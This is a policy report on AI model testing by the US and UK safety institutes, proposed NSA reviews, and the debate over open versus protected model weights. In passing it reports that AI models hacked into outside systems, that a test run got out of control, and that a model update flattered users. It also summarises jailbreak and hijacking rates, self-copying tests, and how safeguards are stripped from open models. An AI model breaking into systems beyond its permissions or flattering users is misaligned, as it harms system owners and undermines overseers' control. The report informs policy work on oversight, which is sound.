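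Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, they could release it anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delays, one of the main complaints about licensing.

The strongest reason to choose the NSA is its extensive knowledge of hacking, much of which is secret. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. A tester who can't see classified information about how foreign states attack networks may not recognise when a model has found a similar method. The NSA already sets the threshold under the June order, so the bill would make that role compulsory and extend it to weapons.

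Having the NSA do the reviews would have drawbacks. The NSA gathers intelligence partly by exploiting flaws in software, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness secret when a civilian agency would want the owner to fix it. The public would also learn little about the reviews. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter was overshadowing risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. A review limited to weapons and cyberattacks would not cover those risks.

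A review before release also does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Gottheimer and Lawler's separate Stop Rogue AI Act comes closer to addressing this problem. It would have NIST write national standards for controlling AI agents, according to CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. So the main supporters of NSA testing also want NIST, the civilian agency, to write standards.

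### Can companies be trusted to test themselves?

Recent events offer evidence for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins before any government tester had found them. But according to a New York Times report that Basu summarised, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord relies on internal safety teams, which are of little use if executives can ignore them.

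Outside evaluators could help if they had enough access. In September, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that Anthropic would offer them desks, badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made the same commitment. People working inside a company could notice problems that a 30-day test would miss. But the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, which gives evaluators a reason to avoid upsetting the companies.

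A law could deal with part of this. *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, a summary of a Reuters story by the Iranian agency Mehr News, describes a bill similar to Anthropic's proposals. Under the bill, developers could pay their evaluators only if the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an immediate danger would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to stop the model. This seems a more promising use of private auditors than the Accord, because auditors would be legally required to report such dangers.

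Government testers can come under pressure too. Two former officials told AP that CAISI staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that the administration could soften findings to please the industry. Some people think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money, though this would not make its findings more credible to anyone who already distrusted the White House.

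### Can government hire the experts?

Kratsios told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported. He said testing and evaluation were important and required money, partly because the experts are hard to recruit. He was less opposed to government testing than his remarks in January might suggest. By then, he and Obernolte seem to have disagreed mostly about scale.

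Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, which shows that a government can recruit such people. IFP's plan would need around 150 technical and policy staff, which is ambitious but not absurd. Leadership turnover may be a bigger problem for CAISI than pay. In April its new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been standing in since. A researcher considering leaving a company for a temporary government post would reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have the same director, or the same purpose, a year later.

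Giving the testing to the NSA would solve only part of the hiring problem. The agency has experts in hacking, but like CAISI it would need help from the Energy Department's laboratories with other dangers. The government could save money by letting each agency test what it knows best and having CAISI coordinate them, although the June order did not give CAISI that role.

### Do tests matter without legal force?

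A voluntary test can influence a developer even if nobody can enforce the result. Companies usually want to fix a serious flaw before their customers find it, and a published report can put off customers, insurers and investors. Tests have much less influence when the results are secret. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, and the White House has kept its testing framework private, so a developer that ignored a warning might face no public criticism.

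The government can also use stronger powers without a testing law, as when the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's models with export controls. This makes voluntary testing riskier for companies. A developer that shares a model early may worry that a bad result will lead to a sudden ban, while a rival that shares nothing avoids the problem for a while. Compulsory review with a fixed deadline would at least treat both companies equally.

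Obernolte's bill would not change this, because under the House Science Committee's text (2026) CAISI would still test companies' models through voluntary agreements. With $100 million, CAISI could therefore do excellent work on models that companies chose to share or that anyone can download, but still know little about the rest.

Giving reviews legal force would do little without enough testers, however. Suppose six developers each released four models or major updates a year that needed NSA review. The NSA would have 24 reviews a year, with about two under way at any time if each took 30 days, or four if each took 60. With 15 people on each review, it would need 30 to 60 testers, costing $10.5 million to $21 million a year at IFP's rate, excluding computing. If Congress passed the bill without that money, reviews would run late and developers could legally release the models anyway.

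The new Congress, in which Democrats control both chambers, may combine these ideas. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that could cause a catastrophe. To use any such power, the government would need testers whose findings could stand up in court. CAISI's current $10 million would pay for only about 20 people at the cost per post in NIST's request.

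## What the two institutes have produced for the money

AISI has published more than CAISI and found more of the flaws that developers acknowledge in their models. It is much less clear that AISI has had more influence over which models companies release. CAISI has probably run about as many tests with a fraction of AISI's budget. But in 2026 the White House removed CAISI's director, restricted what it could publish and gave it little attention when deciding what to do about new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

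The table compares the two offices. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Tests | More than 30 models by December 2025 | More than 40 evaluations by June 2026 |
| Main public results | A report on trends, research papers, free testing software | At least five evaluations of Chinese models, one of them with AISI |
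| Flaws credited in system cards for GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Multiple in each card | None |
| Part in US decisions on those models | None known | Small |

### Staff and tests

AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Its budget is almost six times as large, so it has up to twice as much to spend per employee. Some of the money probably goes on computing and grants to outside researchers. AISI also runs expensive experiments, such as trials with human volunteers, that do not appear in CAISI's published work.

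CAISI does better on the number of tests. AISI's director reported in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. The Standing reported in *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations by June 2026. NIST's website shows only a handful, so most of the 40 were probably private tests. The totals are hard to compare because AISI counted models, while CAISI may have evaluated one model several times. An evaluation can also range from a set of automated questions to months of work by specialists.

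CAISI saves some money by using software that AISI, its more expensive British counterpart, paid to develop. It used AISI's Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, to test the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Public results understate the work of both offices. UK AISI said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. Neither office can publish much detail about weapons tests, some of which are classified. The number of publications therefore depends partly on how much each government allows its testers to reveal.

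### How AISI tested biology instructions

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, covering models released up to that October. The report found that the best models could complete about half of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had no evidence at that point of models trying to copy themselves without being instructed to.

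One of its biology tests is a good example of what the larger budget can buy. AISI tested whether models could write protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for dual-use procedures, which could help either a medical researcher or someone making a weapon. It normally repeated each task 10 times. Other AI models marked the answers from 1 to 10, and a mark below 5 meant that the protocol lacked something essential and would not work. AISI also checked some of the protocols in a laboratory, in case the marks were misleading.

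Models first produced workable protocols in late 2024. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing live virus in a laboratory. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for people using frontier models as for people using only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, the result would imply a success rate of about 54% with a model.

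Someone with good instructions can still fail in the laboratory. But AISI also found that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed laboratory experiments, so practical difficulty may protect the public less than it used to. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse, which means outside scientists can't repeat the test.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

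Much of CAISI's public work measures how far Chinese models trail American ones. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

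In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", which made the evaluation look partly like an advertisement. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It has since published results that are less helpful to American companies. In May 2026 it reported that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026), so promoting American AI is probably not its only aim.

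CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It used a version of item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, choosing the scores that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. The chance that a model will solve a task is then:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

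A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because the institute committed to its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But a single ability score can obscure large differences between subjects. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three sets of school mathematics problems,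 their scores were within about three percentage points of each other.

The table gives a main result from each of the five evaluations.

| Model | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak than American frontier models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
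| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar overall to an American model released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3 (with AISI) | July 2026 | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

CAISI also measured political bias in some of these models. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but only 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the bias.

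The two institutes' results on hacking agree fairly well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model about as capable at hacking as an American model released four months earlier. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind. These lags bear directly on the dispute over releasing weights, so it is useful to have estimates from two offices.

In July the institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, so real companies should be harder to attack. The model's safeguards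 did not stop it from attempting the attack.

The institutes published these results a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service and four days before the company's deadline for publishing the weights. They worked quickly, but neither government could have stopped the release, whatever the testers had found.

### Flaws that developers acknowledge

Testing a model before release can do more good than testing it afterwards, because the developer can still fix what the testers find. Beaumont reported that AISI's tests of biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities in 2025, including new universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of request. AISI also took part in an exercise with the security company Gray Swan that found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have used the same weakness.

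System cards give a rough comparison of what each institute has found. Transformer reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found. Together, the two cards listed at least four vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also credited AISI with testing the model on simulated networks.

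CAISI may still have found flaws in these models. Developers choose what goes into a system card, and CAISI could have reported its findings privately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, released before the White House restricted CAISI's publications, included a section on each institute's cyber tests. Developers may since have become more cautious about describing CAISI's work.

AISI's effect on the safety of the models is even harder to measure. For some kinds of malicious request, AISI found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Its reports may have contributed to that improvement, but developers also have their own security teams and hire other testers, and nobody knows what they would have fixed without AISI. Chinese open-weight models are the closest thing to a comparison group, because CAISI tested them only after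 release. It found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but many other differences between the developers could explain this.

AISI's record also depends on what companies let it test. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI could test Mythos 5 even after a US government review had limited the model to selected US organisations. Anthropic then withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. White House pressure may not have been the only reason, because Anthropic had recently paused some outside cyber tests after AISI's own runs got out of control.

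### CAISI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House demanded his resignation four days later. Some officials attributed the demand to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall replaced Burns. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished an executive order.

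President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Within about a week, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies in private.

Accounts differ on when the halt began, but early June is the better date. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 9 June, and in a letter dated 26 June, Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The confusion comes from an AP report that Congress began asking about the halt in August. An August letter from Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, was largely about a different change. He complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). CAISI had already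 left these out of its DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation in May, a month before the order to stop publishing.

The halt was also incomplete. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report 8 July but included a stock-market value from 17 July, so the final version came out at least five weeks after the halt. The Kimi K3 results followed on 23 July. Both evaluations covered Chinese models, so officials were probably more concerned about what CAISI might reveal about American models.

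Fall resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced Fall out too. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held the post in November, when AP revealed that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

In November the government also refused to give key documents about its voluntary testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The two sides had reached an agreement over the documents in September.

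### The decisions on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

In June the administration forced Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the outcome. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but White House adviser David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders tried to sway it. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to restore access. Forkast reported that the government lifted its controls on Fable on 1 July after negotiations.

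CAISI had a similarly small part in the decision on GPT-5.6. OpenAI limited access to the model after talks with the administration, then released it widely. In its system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was significantly better at hacking. It said the two strongest versions could find software flaws and parts of the code needed to exploit them, but could not by themselves carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target.

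There is little sign that AISI's findings had more influence in Washington. Forkast reported that the government had blocked Fable 5 because of jailbreaks, and that AISI's results suggested the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 might be more serious. OpenAI was still able to release GPT-5.6. Officials may have had good reasons for treating the models differently, since they also delayed GPT-5.6 and could have seen secret evidence, but they did not explain the difference publicly.

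Five Democratic senators called the process "ad hoc and unpredictable" in a letter on 3 August, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers might choose Chinese models if American ones could disappear without explanation. A published CAISI assessment could have given those customers at least part of the explanation, but the White House had stopped CAISI from publishing just as it became most useful.

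Britain's AISI is closer to the people who make decisions. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Beaumont came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. But British ministers cannot block an American model at its source, so AISI's influence has not been tested in a comparable way.

### Money, political backing or connections?

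Funding probably explains much of the difference in published research. CAISI would have struggled to pay for large trials with volunteers and laboratory checks while also testing American and Chinese models. The two offices also had different priorities. The administration told CAISI to study Chinese models, so it might have found fewer flaws in American ones even with a larger budget.

CAISI lost influence in 2026 for reasons other than money, since its funding did not fall. It had expert staff, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning models at OpenAI. It also had support from the industry. OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities in the same week that Trump signed the June order.

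CAISI also had formal connections to other agencies because it chaired the taskforce on national-security risks. But the June order gave it no role of its own, and a White House national-security memo published that week left it out of a section on AI threats. AISI's connections are more useful because ministers want its advice, so their value is hard to separate from political backing. The White House's treatment of CAISI best explains its loss of influence, although Anthropic's dispute with the administration makes 2026 an unusual year to judge by.

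The $16 million increase the White House has requested would therefore probably pay for more tests without making officials more likely to act on the results. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that the $20 million a year in the House bill would let CAISI do similar work, "maybe a little bit better".

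## The case for open weights

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, British law gave the institute no way to get it. A developer cannot withhold an open-weight model in this way, because once the weights are public, anyone can test it, including a foreign government the developer would rather avoid.

Supporters of open weights want to keep that freedom and think it brings many others. Their fullest recent statement is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, published the letter on 24 July, while the White House was considering a ban on Chinese models.

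Many of the signatories had money at stake. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running downloaded models. OpenAI, which does sell closed models, signed later. But it had joined Anthropic in pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry".

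Most of the arguments for open weights predate this dispute. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a more careful version of them. Its 25 authors worked mainly at universities and nonprofits, with a few at companies such as Meta and Hugging Face.

### What people can do with a downloaded model

A researcher who has a model's weights can study how it works inside and repeat an experiment years later. With a closed model, the developer may have retired the version the researcher used. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder research. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have refused to produce. But to trace the source of a model's bias, researchers also need its training data, which developers of open-weight models often do not release.

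Hospitals and banks may be unable to send confidential records to an outside company. With an open-weight model, they can keep the records on their own machines and train the model further on them. A company selling a closed model can partly meet this need by promising not to store what customers send. Amazon makes that promise to customers who run its open-weight model, Ergo, on Amazon's servers, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. Customers who run Ergo on their own machines do not have to rely on the promise.

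Open weights also tend to lower prices. Any firm with enough servers can offer the same model, and competition between these firms pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* explains. Ergo costs about a tenth as much as the closed models that outperform it, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo*. Plenty of customers don't need the best model. "We need something good enough," said Curt Meinhold, a technology executive quoted in The Week's *AI*. But a price close to the cost of computing doesn't cover the cost of training, so the developer has to recover that cost elsewhere or rely on subsidies.

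### Who decides what a model will do

The developer of a closed model decides what the model will refuse, what it costs and who may use it, and governments can influence those decisions. When the Trump administration restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took the model offline, and its customers had no copies of their own. They would still have had copies if they had been able to download the weights.

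Supporters also worry about thousands of businesses depending on the same few models. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used computer chips that left a large share of the world's machines vulnerable at once. Letting users adapt models may increase variety, although adapted copies of one open model can still share its flaws.

Publishing weights spreads control over models much more than control over computing. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. Even at one byte each, they would take up 1.1 terabytes, about 70 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. Most people who want to use Ergo will therefore have to rent computers, quite possibly from Amazon. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce a few companies' dominance of chips and computing.

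### Marginal risk in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for judging how much danger open weights add. One of their worked examples was using AI to find flaws in software.

1. Name the threat. An attacker uses a model to search software for flaws automatically. The attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers need to find only one usable flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Attackers also have older tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program masses of unusual input to see what breaks it.
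3. Describe the existing defences. Organisations protect their systems in layers, scan their own software and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024 the authors knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to automate the search. A closed model was not clearly safer, because its developer would struggle to tell an attacker from a security team doing the same work.
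5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the added risk. Defenders can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The authors assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay to use them, and that better models would not sharply shift the balance towards attackers.

On these assumptions, they judged the marginal risk to be low. They reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people. Open image models, some of which ran on a phone, had made these images much easier for non-experts to produce, and the researchers saw no easy defence.

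They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their review is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the dangers of open models in 2024, but it is only weak evidence that those models were safe.

The method can also understate the effect of a series of releases. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last open one, but the total added risk after ten releases could be large. Measuring every release against the tools available in a fixed year would avoid this, and Kapoor and colleagues allowed for different baselines. They also acknowledged that their steps do not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

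### Defenders have to act first

By autumn 2026, some of the answers for software flaws were out of date. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. Researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim.

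The July letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. The strongest objection to the claim that open models help defenders comes from the Firefox experiment. The defenders had already found the flaws and written the fixes, but publishing the fixes revealed where the flaws were, and users remained exposed until the update arrived.

Browser makers can respond by shipping updates sooner, but many other organisations will find that harder. Even the eight days the British government takes to fix known weaknesses could be too long when an attack is this cheap. Open weights probably help organisations that can find and repair flaws quickly, and leave slower ones worse off.

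Developers can give defenders a head start by keeping a new model's weights private at first and letting defenders use it before anyone else. A draft bill described by Cybersecurity Dive would require AI companies to give maintainers of open-source software access to advanced models that find and fix flaws. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose who gets access. CISA, for example, was still waiting for Mythos weeks after its release. Giving defenders early access and then publishing the weights would partly answer both objections, provided that defenders used the time.

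Keeping weights private does not prevent every attack. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) presented the Hugging Face break-in as a test of Dario Amodei's warning that nobody can revoke published weights. But the models that broke in were under OpenAI's control. The incident therefore better supports Nvidia's reply that the risks "are not unique to open systems", although OpenAI could still shut its models down.

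### What the two governments have said

The US government accepted much of the case for open weights in July 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considered three options in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*. The government could restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor the risks and prepare to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring because it saw too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, but it wanted to keep the option of restricting future models.

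According to the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, officials would track how quickly open models matched closed ones, develop benchmarks and keep enough experts in government to judge the evidence. They could restrict access if the danger grew. NTIA admitted that its report provided "relatively little insight" into future releases, so the recommendation depended on someone doing the monitoring.

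President Biden had commissioned the report in the executive order that Trump later revoked. In July 2025 the new administration moved from monitoring open models towards promoting them. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left release decisions to developers but called for a "supportive environment" for open models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, the plan made NTIA responsible for encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to use them.

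CAISI still does some of the monitoring NTIA wanted by estimating how far Chinese models trail American ones. But in August 2026 the White House told companies that its voluntary testing scheme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that an exempt model might be reviewed later if its abilities jumped. Its weights would already be public by then, so the review could only inform decisions about later models.

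The administration's support for openness applies mainly to American models. In summer 2026 senior officials discussed sanctions and a trade blacklist for Chinese developers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The Decoder reported that after the technology industry objected, officials backed off and turned to making American models more competitive. The White House's list of 15 critical technologies for national security, published that August, omits open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

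The British government seems to have no formal policy for or against publishing weights. Kapoor and colleagues noted that its AI Safety Institute made the subject a priority in 2023, but that committed ministers only to studying it. Narayan advises against releasing a system without adequate control of its risks. The developer of a powerful open model would find this advice difficult to follow, because it loses control of the model when it publishes the weights.

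Britain also has a lot to gain from open weights, because it depends on American models and could lose access to closed ones. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called American support for open models a possible opportunity for middle powers such as the UK.

### The best open models are Chinese

Supporters of American open models also argue that if American companies stopped publishing weights, many users would probably choose a Chinese open model over an American closed one. The United States would lose influence, and the dangerous abilities of the Chinese models would still be available to everyone. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese models as the global default for developers who want to download and modify a model. These models come from companies subject to Beijing's content rules, and CAISI found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack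 than American ones.

In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The leading American one was Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models and Ergo about six. The table compares the two open-weight models with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the closed model at the top of the index Raschka used. The other three rows come from Amazon (2026).

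| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 337 | 323 | 368 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9% | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7% | 21.3% | 70.2% |
| Amazon's private programming test | 58.6% | 65.4% | 78.7% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's announcement, but Ergo won all three of Amazon's private tests. Amazon considers the private tests the most objective measure because it keeps their tasks out of training. However, it drew those tasks from its own businesses, so they may favor Ergo.

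Publishing Ergo probably added little danger, because a model that is better at most things was already free to download. But this defence conflicts with the strategic argument, because an American model has to be better in some way to win users from Chinese ones, and being better at hacking or biology would add more risk. It could instead compete on other qualities, such as speed and price. On Amazon's private programming test, Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes per task, compared with 21.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and cost about 10% less.

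The Manhattan Institute believes that a model can be strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish, but accepts that the range between too weak and too dangerous may be narrow. It also objects that American open releases are one-off events, so businesses cannot plan around them. It proposes giving the leading AI companies the protection from antitrust law that they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The White House's testing scheme does not provide such an evaluation, so the plan would need private auditors or a larger role for CAISI.

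The strategic argument depends on Chinese models staying competitive. Tighter export controls and stronger defences against copying may be slowing Chinese developers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Public money for open models

The US government has put some money directly into open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, to build open models for science, alongside $77 million from Nvidia.

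Researchers can also use the foundation's $30 million computing pilot, the National AI Research Resource, to build or study open models. FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* describes a bill to make the pilot permanent. The House Science Committee approved the House version in June, but the bill has not become law.

The pilot's $30 million budget is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models, would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 prices. The entire budget would have covered that five times, but Ergo is far larger than any Llama 2 model, and the pilot has to serve researchers in many fields.

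The Action Plan also promised to improve the market for computing power. A start-up that wants 1,000 AI chips at a low price often has to commit to renting them for two or three years, according to the newsletter Interconnects. Shorter contracts would help small developers without the government paying for the chips.

A House subcommittee approved the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September. The bill would have the Commerce Department remove barriers to the use of American open models and publish comparisons with foreign ones (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Evans' announcement gave no funding figure. For now, any American open model near the frontier will probably have to come from a company that can afford to train it and sees a commercial reason to give it away.

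## The case for protected weights

Anthropic did not sign the July letter supporting open weights. It keeps its weights private, which lets it see how customers use its models. In 2026 it disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably not have known.

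Anthropic profits from selling access to its models, so, like Nvidia, it has a commercial interest in the policy it favours. But many researchers with no models to sell describe the risks of publishing weights in much the same way.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) accepts that open weights spread research and power more widely. Four of its authors work at AISI. The paper argues for better safeguards for open models rather than a ban, but states bluntly that developers keep little control over them.

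Users can retrain a downloaded model to accept dangerous requests, and they can run it without the filters that usually check a closed model's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues conclude that someone with enough data and effort can remove the safeguards from any model, so developers can only hope to increase the data and effort required. People have shared thousands of text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

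The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that most people lack the skill or motive to alter a model. But one skilled person can do it and share the result with thousands of people who couldn't have done it themselves. The report adds that attackers may be able to find weaknesses in closed models by studying similar open ones.

Developers can't withdraw a published model either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month. NTIA noted a partial exception for very large models, which are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request might have some effect.

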